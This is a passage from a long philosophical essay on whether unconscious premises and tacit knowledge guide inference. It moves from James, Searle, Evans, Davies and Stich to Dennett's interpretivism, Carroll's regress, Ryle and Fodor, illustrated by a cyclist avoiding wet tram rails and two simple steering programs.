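Only the first follows from his definition. If an idea has to be conscious, a state she isn't conscious of isn't an idea. This settles how to use the word "idea" but leaves open what happens in her brain. Freud's complaint about people who define "mental" as "conscious" applies here.

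The second is a claim about how the brain works, so a definition can't establish it. James also doesn't hold to it consistently. In his reply to the third proof, B's own brain tract joins A to C, so a separate state for B is present and active. In his reply to the seventh, the overtone has no process of its own. He denies an unconscious idea in both replies, but he denies a separate state only in his reply to the seventh.

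The third is stronger still, and James's own words count against it. He says that a merely physical brain process may take the place of an idea, perform much the same function and "refer to the same object". A process that refers to the rails, and guides her steering as the thought of slippery rails would have, is most of what people now mean by an unconscious representation.

The overtone looks like his best case for the third reading, because it affects what he thinks while he seems to have no state that is about it. As a simplified example, suppose a voice reaches some part of the brain as three signals, one for the main tone and one for each of two overtones, and the friend's name comes to mind when the signals add up to at least 10. The friend's voice gives 5 + 3 + 2 = 10. Without the last overtone, the total would be 8 and the name wouldn't come to mind. But another voice might give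 6 + 4 + 0 = 10, so a part of the brain that receives only the total can't detect whether that overtone was there.

At that stage there is no separate state for the overtone, which supports the second reading. But there may still be plenty of content. The total leads James to think that his friend is speaking, and when a stranger's voice also gives 10, he mistakes the stranger for his friend. So the case suggests, at most, that the brain can identify a person without representing each of the clues it uses.

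Even that depends on where in the brain we look. The inner ear sorts sounds roughly by frequency, so something at an earlier stage does respond to the overtone. James can't say whether the overtone is there, but this earlier signal may persist in some form that he can't report. One could test this by checking whether hearing his friend made him better at picking out the same overtone in a violin note. If it did, the overtone would probably have a state of its own that more than one task can use.

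The overtone also differs from a premise. It is part of what James hears, so it corresponds to the rain in the cyclist's case. The premise about slippery rails corresponds to something like "a voice that sounds like this is my friend's". We learn very little about how the brain stores that general connection from showing that the brain uses an overtone without a separate idea of it.

### Did James reject unconscious processes?

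Psychologists have long read this chapter as an attack on the unconscious in general. *William James and the Unconscious*, an article in *Psychological Science*, calls this a misunderstanding. It argues that James was attacking the "mind-stuff" theory, which holds that a mental state is a compound of many tiny ones, and that the theory's supporters had taken over the word "unconscious". It also argues that James elsewhere accepted the idea of what we would now call unconscious processes, and contributed to their study through his work on habit, the "fringe" of consciousness and the way people can make progress on a problem without consciously thinking about it.

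The chapter supports the first part of this. James compares the mind-stuff theory to giving twelve men one word each of a sentence and standing them close together. However hard each man thinks of his word, none of them thinks the whole sentence. Likewise, he argues, a thousand small feelings do not add up to one large feeling, because each remains what it was. His opponents could escape this argument by saying that the large feeling is a thousand small ones *unconsciously*. James therefore needs the principle that a feeling is exactly what it feels like, and he introduces the ten proofs in order to defend it.

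Eric Thomas Weber reads James differently. In *James's Critiques of the Freudian Unconscious* (2012), he argues that Freud's 1915 essay repeats many arguments James had answered twenty-five years earlier, without acknowledging his answers, and that nobody should count James as a supporter of Freud's unconscious. Freud also appeals to ideas that come from nowhere, conclusions we reach without knowing how, and hypnosis, which closely match the third, fourth, fifth and seventh of the proofs James answered.

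The two interpretations are compatible if we distinguish ideas from brain processes. James accepted that brain processes we aren't conscious of help produce our judgments, but he denied that these processes are ideas. This distinction also limits his argument against Freud. James shows that forgetting or brain activity could explain each of the facts, so they don't prove that unconscious ideas exist, but he doesn't show that his explanations are better in every case. None of the ten proofs rests on what Freud thought was his most compelling evidence, the claim that patients improve when an analyst makes their hidden wishes conscious.

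### Unconscious, but able to become conscious

A century after James, the American philosopher John Searle defended a less strict version of the same principle, which he called the connection principle. He allowed that beliefs, desires and other states with content can be unconscious, but only if they are "in principle accessible to consciousness" (quoted in González Castán, *The Connection Principle and the classificatory scheme of reality*).

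Searle based his argument on the fact that we always think of a thing under some aspect. The cyclist may think of the same strip of steel as a slippery surface or as the property of the tram company, and these are different thoughts. Searle held that a description of her neurons alone can't determine which of the two she has in mind, and that only consciousness can. While a belief is unconscious, only the neurons exist, so its aspect can only lie in their capacity to produce one kind of conscious thought rather than another. On this view, unconscious states are mental only in a derivative way (Smith 1999, *John Searle*). This capacity is very close to James's predisposition, except that Searle is willing to call it a belief.

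Searle can credit the cyclist with the unconscious belief that wet rails are slippery if she can say so when someone asks. He can't do the same for the rules that linguists believe speakers follow. In many English accents, "finger" has a hard *g* that "singer" lacks, and the pattern fits a rule that the *g* drops out of words formed from verbs ending in *-ng*. If speakers with such an accent are told that "to bling" means to look under tables, they will call someone who does it a "blinger" without the hard *g*. They can't have memorised a word they have only just heard, but few of them could state the rule. Searle would say that nothing in them represents the rule, and that brain processes alone can explain what they do.

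One critic attacked the words "in principle". Searle accepts that people could want water even if a blockage always kept that desire from becoming conscious, because they have the same brain state that makes the rest of us consciously want water. The critic then imagines people who are conscious of the rule about "singer" and "finger", and who have the same brain state as ordinary speakers whenever they apply it. By Searle's reasoning, ordinary speakers also represent the rule, and a blockage keeps them from being conscious of it. The same argument applies to any unconscious rule, so the principle would no longer exclude anything. Searle could insist that only real people count, but he would then have to explain why the content of one person's brain state should depend on who else exists.

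Other critics reject Searle's step from aspects to consciousness. *Searle and the "deep unconscious"* (1996) draws on the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who defines a state's content by its function, so that a state nobody could become conscious of can still be about something. González Castán objects that Searle gives no coherent picture of unconscious mental states. If a person's neurons can reliably produce the thought that rails are slippery, rather than the thought that the tram company owns them, then something about the neurons already distinguishes the two thoughts. Searle needs to explain why that difference isn't enough for content before the conscious thought occurs.

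### Unconscious knowledge in the connections

The Australian philosophers Gerard O'Brien and Jonathan Opie reached a conclusion like James's by way of neural networks. In his doctoral thesis, *Consciousness* (1998), which draws on their joint papers, Opie treats the brain as a collection of networks in which many simple units excite and inhibit one another until their activity settles into a stable pattern. He proposes that these stable patterns *are* conscious experiences, and calls this a vehicle theory because it identifies consciousness with the physical vehicles of representation. Most rival theories instead explain consciousness by what the brain does with its representations, which leaves room for representations that never become conscious.

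The theory relies on a distinction between explicit and inexplicit information. In Opie's usage, a system represents information explicitly if each item has its own physically distinct object, such as one pattern of activity. Information is inexplicit if the system holds it only as a disposition or has it built into its basic operations. Connection strengths hold information inexplicitly, since they determine which pattern forms when a given signal arrives.

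On this view, no unconscious representation guided the cyclist. If a stable pattern in her brain stood for slippery rails, she had some experience of it, however faint or quickly forgotten. If she had no such experience, her knowledge of rails affected her only through the strengths of her neural connections, which led from the sight of the rain to the turn. James likewise allowed only conscious ideas and lasting changes in the brain. But Opie accepts that the lasting changes hold information, so his theory does not imply that her behaviour lacked content.

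Many experiments seem to show active representations without consciousness. In the early 1970s, James Lackner and Merrill Garrett played a different recording into each of a listener's ears and asked the listener to attend to only one. Listeners could report little about the other recording beyond details such as whether the speaker was a man or a woman. Yet what the speaker said affected how they understood ambiguous sentences in the recording they were attending to, so something in them had evidently processed the meaning of words they couldn't report.

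Opie answers evidence of this kind in two general ways. He argues that many experiments claiming direct evidence of unconscious representations have flawed methods, and that networks could produce the results cited as indirect evidence without any such representations. He also holds that experience has many simultaneous streams, which arise separately in different parts of the brain. A listener could then have had some experience of the second recording that never reached the parts responsible for attention and report.

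That last possibility protects the theory but makes it harder to test. If people can have experiences they cannot report, failing to report the meaning of a word is no longer good evidence that the meaning was unconscious. Opie could count any active state found in such an experiment as another unreported experience. To test his theory against its rivals, researchers would need a measure of consciousness that doesn't depend on what people can report and doesn't assume that every stable pattern is conscious.

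## The case for content built into the system's structure

If lasting connections in the brain can hold information, as Opie allows, we need a way to tell which information they hold. Linguists faced a version of this problem in the 1960s. Speakers seem to follow many rules they can't state, like the one about "singer" and "finger". In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky held that speakers have internalised a system of such rules, though they may never be able to become aware of them. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge of grammar.

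Chomsky usually spoke of the rules as represented in the mind. But some philosophers have developed his idea without requiring an inner sentence that states the rule or an active idea of it. On their view, someone can know a premise because of how her abilities are organised.

### Fitting a rule and being guided by it

The American philosopher W. V. Quine, in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970), asked what could make a claim like Chomsky's true. He imagined two systems of English grammar, one in the old Latin style and one more streamlined, that allow the same infinite set of sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the first system, boys at another learn it from the second, and they all end up sounding alike. Both systems *fit* the speech of all the boys, because both describe it correctly, but each system *guides* only the boys who learned from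 it.

Quine holds that a rule guides people only if they know it, can state it, and behave as they do because of it. Native speakers of English fit both systems of grammar without being guided by either, just as a falling stone fits the law of falling bodies. The cyclist's detours likewise fit the premise that wet rails are slippery, but they also fit any other premise that would justify the same detours.

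Chomsky's claim falls between fitting and guiding, since it implies that one of two equally accurate grammars can be the one that speakers really use. Suppose one grammar divides a sentence ABC into AB and C, while another divides it into A and BC. We can't tell which is right from speakers' judgments about which sentences are grammatical, because the two grammars allow exactly the same sentences. Asking speakers what the real parts of the sentence are doesn't help either, because we don't yet know what would make one answer correct. Quine concluded that the difference must appear in something else that speakers are disposed to do, such as which inferences or rewordings they accept.

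Quine's test for guidance is too strict, since it isn't obvious why a rule couldn't affect someone who can't state it. His request for evidence is harder to dismiss. In *Quine and Chomsky*, King writes that most philosophers think Chomsky met this request, but argues that he did not. King prefers the approach of the philosopher Michael Devitt, who separates the rules that describe how sentences are built from the rules speakers use to process them. On this view, a grammar can be true of a language even if no one's brain uses it.

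### One hundred sentences

The British philosopher Gareth Evans found evidence of the kind Quine wanted in a very small imaginary language, which he described in 1981. It has ten names and ten predicates, and each sentence combines one name with one predicate, so there are 100 sentences. One name refers to John and another to Harry, and one predicate means "is bald" and another "is happy".

Suppose two speakers understand every sentence. The first has a separate disposition for each of the 100 sentences, like a tourist who has memorised whole phrases from a phrasebook. The second has one state for each word and one way of combining them, which makes 10 + 10 + 1 = 21 items. Asked what each sentence means, both speakers give the same 100 answers.

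An injury could affect the two speakers differently. If it destroys one of the first speaker's dispositions, she may no longer understand "John is bald", but she still understands the other 99 sentences. If it destroys the second speaker's state for "John", she can no longer understand any of the ten sentences about John. If she also loses her state for "bald", she can no longer understand 10 + 10 − 1 = 19 sentences, since "John is bald" contains both words.

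The two speakers also learn differently. Suppose an eleventh name enters the language, and both speakers hear it in one sentence and work out whom it refers to. The second speaker can then understand sentences that combine the name with the nine other predicates, while the first has to learn each of those sentences separately.

Evans proposed that to know a theory of meaning tacitly is to have a set of dispositions, one for each word with its own entry in the theory. By a disposition he meant a real underlying state that causes the speaker's responses. Wright (1986), in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project?*, contrasts this with the idea that speakers implicitly *believe* the entries. On Evans's version, the entries describe how speakers form beliefs about what sentences mean, and speakers need not have beliefs about the entries themselves.

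A philosophical essay, *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), adds a third possible speaker. She also has one state for each word, but the rule for combining words is built into each predicate instead of being separate. Her state for "bald", for instance, already determines what happens when any name comes before it. She needs 20 items, one fewer than the second speaker. Martin Davies alludes to this difference in the title of a 1987 paper, where he asks whether "a 5% difference" can matter.

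Losing a name affects the second and third speakers equally, but a change in the rule would affect them differently. For example, the community might adopt a convention under which putting "John" before "bald" means that John is *not* bald, and so on for every other sentence.

| What the speaker has | Items | Loss of one item | A new name | The perverse convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One disposition per sentence | 100 | Costs 1 sentence | 10 new items | 100 changes |
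| One state per word and a separate rule | 21 | A name or predicate costs 10 sentences; the rule costs all 100 | 1 new item | 1 change |
| One state per word, with the rule inside each predicate | 20 | Costs 10 sentences | 1 new item | 10 changes |

All three speakers fit the same rules, but their other dispositions show which rules match how each one works. None of them needs to be able to state a rule, so this is a form of Chomsky's middle ground.

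### One cause for each shared premise

Davies generalized Evans's idea into the common-cause condition, which requires that a single internal state explain all the inferences that share a premise. Heal (1994) spells out this condition in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*. A person tacitly knows a theory if, for each proposition in it, she has a separate internal element that leads from her explicit starting points to her explicit conclusions. The causal dependencies among these elements must also match the logical dependencies among the propositions. If she loses an element, she should lose every conclusion that relied on it.

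The cyclist might conclude that she should take the other street in the rain, slow down where someone has just hosed the road, and warn the friend with the pram. All three conclusions make sense if wet rails are slippery. She tacitly knows this premise if one state explains all three, even if nothing in her brain becomes active as a thought about rails. A fall on a freshly hosed street could be a learning test. If she then starts to take the detour in the rain and warn her friends, though the fall taught her neither response directly, the responses probably have a common source. News of the rough coating is a revision test, because a single correction should change all three conclusions.

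This weakens one argument for unconscious ideas. Their defenders say that when one new fact changes many responses, that is a good sign that the responses share an inner item. But the shared item may be a standing state that never takes the form of an idea or a sentence, whatever Fodor says about causation by content. The condition also works only when there are several related inferences to test. If the slipperiness of rails affected only how she steers at one corner, the condition couldn't distinguish a premise from a habit.

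Davies saw that losing several abilities at once doesn't prove they depended on a single state. He imagined a speaker who stores the meanings of 100 sentences separately, in a grid of memory cells with a row for each name and a column for each predicate. Each row and each column has its own nutrient supply. If the supply to the "John" row fails, she loses ten sentences at once, exactly as if she had lost a single state for "John". Similarly, if one blood vessel supplied the brain tissue behind several of the cyclist's independent habits about trams, a small stroke could remove them all, even though they had never shared a premise.

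His answer was that the nutrients are not sensitive to the information in the cells. Suppose a speaker learns from one sentence that the name she took for John's is really his brother's. If she has a single state for the name, she would reinterpret all ten sentences containing it, but if she has the grid, she would correct only one cell. Revision is therefore a better test than loss of whether she has a single state for the name.

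*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* doubts that this is enough and asks why someone couldn't invent a similar trick for revision. We could add a device to the grid that copies any correction in one cell to the rest of its row. But this device would have to pick out what the ten cells have in common, which is the contribution of one name. The more reliably it did this for every kind of correction, the more it would resemble a state for the name, spread over more machinery. The essay is right, though, that Davies still needs to explain what makes such a structure carry information rather than just have effects.

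Wright raised the related difficulty that the patterns may show sensitivity to the shapes of the words, with nothing in the speaker's states about what the words mean. Miller, in *Tacit Knowledge* (1997), defends Davies and argues that Wright's own alternative depends on the same matching of causes to logic. According to the 2020 essay, Miller replies that a theory whose success depends on producing the right meanings is a theory of meaning, whatever terms it uses.

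The cyclist's case is a milder form of the same difficulty. One shared state might make her avoid the rails, slow down and warn her friend, but that doesn't tell us whether the state concerns slipperiness, the groove or just a dislike of that street. We have to look at which conclusions depend on the state. If hearing about the coating changes her behaviour but hearing that the company has filled in the groove doesn't, the state is more likely to concern slipperiness.

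Heal gives a stranger example of how little the condition requires. Suppose a woman had a spare heart in her body, and a process she wasn't aware of could experiment on it. Someone asks her what happens to a man's heart when he climbs three flights of stairs. The process feeds the spare heart the right inputs, and the answer "120 beats a minute" comes to her mind. The spare heart's size, layout and muscle strength each affect a group of her answers. If an illness weakened the muscle, all the answers that depended on its strength would change together.

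Heal concludes that the woman would have a tacit theory of hearts just by having a heart she can consult. She uses the example to show that Davies's condition makes it hard to distinguish the view that we predict other people using a theory of minds from the view that we use our own mind as a model. She notes that this sort of tacit theory seems bound to be true if other people's hearts are like the spare one, and she thinks this makes it better than the ordinary sort. But a representation has to be capable of being wrong, and it is not clear that the strength of a muscle represents anything about other hearts, correctly or incorrectly. Someone might therefore meet Davies's condition without representing the premise.

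### Premises that other beliefs cannot reach

Suppose some state in the cyclist does stand for the slipperiness of wet rails, but only her steering can use it. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, named such states "subdoxastic". They help to cause beliefs but are not beliefs themselves.

One of his examples comes from the vision scientist Béla Julesz's experiments on depth perception. Each eye sees a 100-by-100 grid of random black and white dots. The grids are identical except that Julesz has shifted a block of dots sideways in one of them. People see the block in front of or behind the other dots, but can't say why. Something in them has presumably registered how far the block is shifted, but they have no access to that information.

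Stich thinks beliefs differ from subdoxastic states in two ways. First, people can normally become aware of what they believe and report it when asked. To allow for Freud's unconscious beliefs, he adds that a belief may stay unconscious if some mechanism actively blocks access to it. Second, beliefs are "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can help to produce almost any other when combined with suitable further beliefs. Subdoxastic states lead only to a narrow range of conclusions.

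His test case is a rule of grammar, *r*. Suppose you believe that if *r* is true, Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If you also believe *r*, as a linguist might, you are likely to conclude that Chomsky is seriously mistaken. But if *r* is only stored in the part of your brain that processes language, you won't draw that conclusion, even though you have used *r* all your life.

We can give the cyclist a similar test. She reads that the law requires the tram company to put up signs if wet rails are slippery. If she believes that they are slippery, she can infer that the company must put up signs. If the information is available only to whatever controls her steering, she can't make that inference unless she works out some other way that the rails are slippery.

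Stich thinks content built into a system's structure could still be a premise. He was replying to the philosopher Gilbert Harman, who held that we infer how far away things are from cues such as texture and overlap. Because Harman also assumed that inference takes place only between beliefs, he ended up calling the stimulation of the retina a belief. He had trouble saying what its content was and suggested that perhaps nobody could put it into words. Stich instead drops the assumption that only beliefs take part in inference. If the steps from retina to belief resemble ordinary reasoning closely enough, which he considers an empirical question, they are inferences whose starting points are not beliefs. Those starting points can have quite ordinary content.

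Evans was less willing to group such states with beliefs, and Wright illustrates the reason with a rat that got sick after eating a certain food and now avoids it. We may say the rat believes the food is poisonous, but this "belief" only leads it to avoid the food. A person with the same belief might also, depending on what she wants, keep the food from her family, take tiny doses to build up resistance, or eat enough to get sick and miss an appointment. Likewise, a cyclist who believed that wet rails were slippery might choose the street *with* rails when it rained, in order to practise controlling a skid.

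*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* denies that tacit knowledge is a form of knowledge, because a speaker may lack the concepts a linguist uses to state the rules and can't offer the rules as reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* describes a less drastic option, in which these states have a special kind of content that can be true or false even though the person lacks the concepts needed to express it.

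In *The fragmented mind*, Drayson distinguishes between making such claims about the whole person and making them only about some part of her, such as her visual system. If we ascribe a premise to the whole person, we have to explain why she can't state it or apply it elsewhere. One strategy comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who had believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He explained this inconsistency by saying that his beliefs had been divided into fragments, which guided him in different situations and never all at once. Other philosophers tie beliefs to purposes, so that the cyclist might believe *for steering* that rails are slippery and not believe it for giving advice. Drayson notes a difficulty here, since Evans thought that someone who can't see the connection between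 thoughts that use the same concept doesn't really grasp either of them.

That problem disappears if we ascribe the premise only to a part of the cyclist. But then the premise can explain why she turned without being *her reason* for turning, and it can't support her answer when her colleague asks. So an isolated premise may be a premise in the processing that produced her turn but not in her own reasoning.

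There is also a limit to how isolated a state can be and still represent a premise. Rules of grammar are cut off from beliefs about Chomsky, but each rule affects a huge number of sentences, which is how linguists can tell one rule from another. If a state led only from rain to one turn of the handlebars, we would have no comparable way to work out what it was about, and little reason to call it more than a link between the two.

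A state can also have one of the two marks of belief without the other. *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, a blog post that shares Stich's title, describes someone who is ready to judge consciously that *r* is true, and who believes that if *r* is true then Chomsky is mistaken, but who isn't disposed to combine the two. It seems natural to say that she believes *r* and is reasoning badly. If so, isolation from other beliefs isn't enough to make a state subdoxastic, and conscious access matters more than Stich's second mark suggests.

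### The program that wants its queen out

Some philosophers think this attention to inner states is unnecessary. According to interpretivism, to have a belief or desire is to be a system whose behaviour makes most sense if we ascribe that state to it. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett is the best-known defender of this view, though he later worried about the label. He recommended taking what he called the intentional stance, which means treating the system as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly.

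In a 1977 review of Fodor's *The Language of Thought*, Dennett recalled hearing a programmer complain that a rival's chess program thought it should bring its queen out early. The remark was useful because an opponent who took it seriously could expect to chase that queen around the board, even though nothing in the program represented the aim.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a program scores moves higher if they let the moved piece reach more squares. Each side begins by moving the pawn in front of its king two squares. White's queen can now reach 4 squares, but from h5 it could reach 13. Moving the bishop to c4 would raise its count from 5 to 9, and moving the knight to f3 would raise its count from 3 to 5. The program therefore brings out its queen, even though it only has instructions for counting squares.

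Evans and Davies would want to know more about how the program works. If deleting the instruction to count squares stopped the early queen moves, those moves would have a common cause, but that cause would be a preference for mobility. If the moves came from dozens of unrelated tactics instead, they would have no common cause, and no single deletion would stop them. Dennett would ascribe the same attitude to both programs as long as doing so predicted their moves. For him, the premise that the queen should come out early is in the overall pattern of moves, and nothing inside the program has to correspond to it.

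One objection is that such ascriptions are indeterminate. We could say the program thinks that bringing its queen out early strengthens its attack, or that doing so keeps the opponent busy. Both would explain the same moves, and if the moves come from many small tactics, nothing in the code favours either. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, applies this objection to Chalmers's hope of producing a running log of an AI system's beliefs, desires and other attitudes. If several incompatible sets of attitudes fit the system equally well, there is no single log to recover, and its contents will depend on the interpreter's choices. The abstract concludes that we must either give up interpretivism or find stricter constraints on good interpretations.

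Interpretivists have two replies. The American philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations to temperature scales. Two interpretations can describe the same facts differently, just as 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. Dennett accepted more indeterminacy. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he allowed that two interpretations might disagree about particular beliefs, with no deeper fact to decide between them, and still both pick out a real pattern that lets people predict what the system will do.

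Davidson's reply works when the rival interpretations amount to translations of each other. It doesn't cover slippery rails and the groove beside them, which are different dangers. We don't need it there, because the two premises would lead the cyclist to behave differently in dry weather. Dennett's reply covers any disagreement that remains after every such test. But if no fact settles which premise the cyclist relied on, an explanation that names one of them is partly our own choice.

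Another objection is that interpretivism attributes beliefs too easily. If predictable behaviour is enough, a thermostat believes that the room is cold. A lectern could also believe that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and want to stay there, since this would perfectly predict that it won't move. Dennett raised the lectern example and answered that the interpretation gives us no predictive power we didn't already have. He was more willing to credit thermostats with beliefs, because he thought they differ from us only in degree. As a system becomes more complicated and deals with its surroundings in more ways, he argued, far fewer interpretations will fit it.

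Ned Block pressed the objection by imagining a machine that contains a list of every sensible conversation of a certain length and looks up its next remark. It would behave as if it had beliefs, but it seems to have none. It is a huge version of Evans's first speaker, who has a separate disposition for every sentence. Interpretivists can reply that nobody could build it. If there were only 1,000 sensible remarks at each step, a list of ten-remark conversations would still need 1,000^10 = 10^30 entries, while a human brain has about 10^11 neurons. Anything that really converses must therefore have a more compact structure inside.

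That is a good reply about whole conversations, but it doesn't help with a single unspoken premise. A hundred separate links from wet weather to cautious cycling would easily fit in a brain, and they could make the cyclist behave on ordinary days exactly as if she had one piece of knowledge about rails. An interpretivist can still appeal to how she behaves after the news of the coating. But if a coach then drilled all hundred links one by one until they matched the news, her behaviour would again support the same interpretation. The interpretivist would have to say that she knew about the coating just as someone with a single state did, or accept that the structure behind her behaviour also matters.

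## Whether every premise could be represented

An argument from the 1890s shows that not everything that guides a person's inferences can be represented inside her. It therefore limits a simple principle that people who accept that inner structure matters might hope for: whenever a premise guides someone, something inside her represents it. Supporters and opponents of inner representations have both used the argument, and they disagree about how much it rules out.

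Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a short dialogue that the journal *Mind* printed in 1895, begins with a fragment of Euclid:

- (A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) Those two sides are equal to each other.

A is the axiom that a child, in James's seventh proof, applies without ever having heard it. The Tortoise accepts A and B, and challenges Achilles to force him by logic to accept Z. Achilles points out that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise hasn't accepted that yet, so Achilles writes it in his notebook as C, and the Tortoise accepts it. The Tortoise still doesn't accept Z. Achilles protests that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, but that is one more claim, D. The Tortoise accepts D too, and then asks for E. When the narrator passes by some months later,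 they have written down a thousand and one steps.

Adding premises can't close the gap between the premises and Z, because each new premise enlarges the set that the next one has to mention. Given *n* premises, the Tortoise asks for another stating that those *n* lead to Z. Adding it makes *n* + 1 premises, and none of them states that all *n* + 1 lead to Z.

Nobody replied to Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* in his lifetime, though philosophers now treat it as a classic, according to an introduction of the same title by Abeles and Moktefi (2017).

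Suppose Achilles had instead written the cyclist's reasoning in his notebook: these rails are wet (A), wet rails are slippery (B), so these rails are slippery (Z). Her unspoken premise, B, can be written down without starting a regress. The regress starts when the rule that takes her from A and B to Z is added as another premise (C). So the regress concerns rules of inference first of all, and any conclusion about B needs a further argument.

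### Ryle's pupil

In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle used the puzzle to attack the view that an action is intelligent only if the person first considers a suitable proposition and lets it guide her. People can consider propositions well or badly. If considering one intelligently required first considering another, nobody could ever begin to act intelligently. Ryle compared this to a world in which no one has any money, so no one can get a loan.

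In Ryle's version of Carroll's story, a pupil understands an argument's premises and its conclusion but can't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil recites this and still can't see it. Ryle thinks the pupil lacks an ability, so more information won't help. To know a rule of inference is to be able to move from some facts to others, and people could do that long before Aristotle wrote any of the rules down. Similarly, a strong chess player could teach a weak one every maxim she knows, and he could memorise them all but still play badly because he doesn't notice when they apply.

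Ryle also dismissed the reply that good reasoners know the rules "implicitly", calling it a shuffle. The reply credits people with acknowledging truths while conceding that nobody need find them doing so, and a person could acknowledge all those truths and still be a fool in practice. This objection mostly doesn't apply to tacit knowledge as Evans and Davies describe it. Ryle's pupil can have the formula without the ability to apply it. But a speaker who meets Davies's common-cause condition has a state that takes her from premises to conclusions, so she has the ability too, unless something else in her has broken down.

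Ryle also distinguished intelligent action from blind habit. A recruit learns to slope arms by drill, but he has to be taught to read a map, and in the process he learns to notice and correct his own mistakes. So Ryle could say that a cyclist who knows how to ride in the wet will drop her detour when she hears about the coating, even if she has never considered the proposition that wet rails are slippery. He doesn't explain what inside her makes that flexibility possible.

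### The little man and his library

Fodor thought psychologists had to explain that. *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation* (Fodor, 1968) begins with a deliberately silly story about how we tie our shoes. A little man in your head keeps a library. When you intend to tie your shoes, he takes down the volume on shoe-tying, reads the instruction to take the left end of the lace in the left hand, and pushes the button labelled with that instruction. The button sets off wheels, levers and hydraulics, and your hand takes hold of the lace.

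Fodor answered the objection that the little man needs a little man of his own by adding more little men with simpler jobs. One is in charge of grasping shoelaces, and others under him have jobs as simple as bending the fingers of the left hand. As the jobs become simpler, they need less understanding, until machinery can do them. The original little man is only a stand-in for psychological faculties that, as Fodor admitted, no correct theory could yet specify. He reads the instruction about the lace and pushes the button, but what happens next doesn't require anyone to read an instruction.

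In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor used a computer to give the same answer. A programmer writes in one language, and the machine translates the program into its machine language. It doesn't need a third language to interpret the machine language, because engineers have built it so that each formula in that language sets off the right physical operation. Fodor also answered critics who said that if organisms follow rules unconsciously, planets might as well follow Kepler's laws. He replied that a representation of the rule is one of the causes of the organism's behaviour, whereas no representation of Kepler's laws causes a planet's motion.

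In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn later put the distinction in general terms. Some of a computer's functions have to be wired in, for reasons they say parallel Carroll's. If the machine never needs to inspect or change its program, engineers can wire in all of it. But the machine's data, the symbols it works on, must be explicit. A program that analyses English sentences must therefore represent the structure of each sentence, but it doesn't have to represent the grammar it uses to find that structure. So even someone who believes in a language of thought can agree with Searle that no inner sentence states the rule about "singer" and "finger".

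Tanney (2009), in *Ryle's Regress and the Philosophy of Cognitive Science*, objects that this escapes the regress by changing the subject. Ryle was writing about deliberating and considering, which people do well or badly. A mechanism that does neither won't start a regress, but we then need some other reason to think that people contain such a mechanism. Tanney also argues that rules, unlike causes, set standards. She gives the example of putting a cup of milk into oatmeal cookies when she was very young. Pointing to the recipe, which specified a tablespoon, shows what she did wrong, but a causal account of how the milk got into the bowl wouldn't.

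She is right that stopping the regress is no evidence for stored rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* likewise holds that bringing mental representations into the dispute begs the question against Ryle. Fodor has shown only that a system *could* read some of its rules and run on others without reading them. To find out whether a particular system does this, we need to know what difference it would make.

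### Two programs for a wet morning

Imagine two programs that steer a bicycle along the cyclist's route. The first has two items in its memory:

1. If rain, then slippery rails.
2. If slippery rails, then other street.

Its machinery also has one general rule, which adds *q* to the memory whenever the memory contains both *p* and an item of the form "if *p*, then *q*". Another mechanism turns the handlebars when "other street" appears. At the end of each ride the program erases everything except the numbered items.

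The second program is a mechanical version of one of James's short-cuts. Its only instruction turns the handlebars when a sensor detects rain.

On a rainy morning, the first program starts with "rain", uses item 1 to add "slippery rails", uses item 2 to add "other street", and turns. The second turns straight away. On a dry morning, neither turns. Someone who sees only the route can't tell which program is steering.

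Now the tram company coats the rails, and a programmer deletes item 1 from the first program. That program then rides straight on in the rain, though its general rule and item 2 are unchanged. The second program contains nothing about rails for her to delete. She can make it ride straight on too by removing its only instruction, but she has to work out that slippery rails were the reason for that instruction. If the premise was ever represented, it was in the mind of whoever wrote the second program.

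The programs also differ when she wants to use the information in a new way. Suppose that before the coating arrives, she wants the bicycle to warn a friend who is pushing a pram. In the first program she adds "if slippery rails, then warn friend", along with a mechanism that sounds the warning. Rain now leads to both the detour and the warning, without any change to item 1. In the second program she has to add another instruction that goes directly from rain to the warning. Once the coating is there, deleting item 1 corrects both of the first program's responses. The second program needs two corrections, and if she removes only the detour, the bicycle will ride beside the rails in the rain but still warn her friend to keep away from them.

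An ordinary computer holds both programs in memory as strings of symbols, and Fodor and Pylyshyn acknowledge that a computer that stores its programs can treat them as data. But the symbols of the second program give an instruction about rain and handlebars, and none of them stands for slippery rails.

The first program also illustrates the regress. If the programmer moves its general rule out of the machinery and into memory as item 0, the memory contains items 0, 1 and 2 and "rain", but nothing happens. The program has only what Ryle called the "museum-possession" of its rule. The programmer could add a machine that reads item 0 and carries it out. Alan Turing showed that one machine can do this for any other, given a description of it. But the added machine also runs on rules, and at least some of those have to be in its machinery.

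Calling item 1 a premise about rails is generous. If the programmer replaced "slippery rails" with "X17" throughout, the bicycle would take the same route, so the label alone can't give the item its content.

### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

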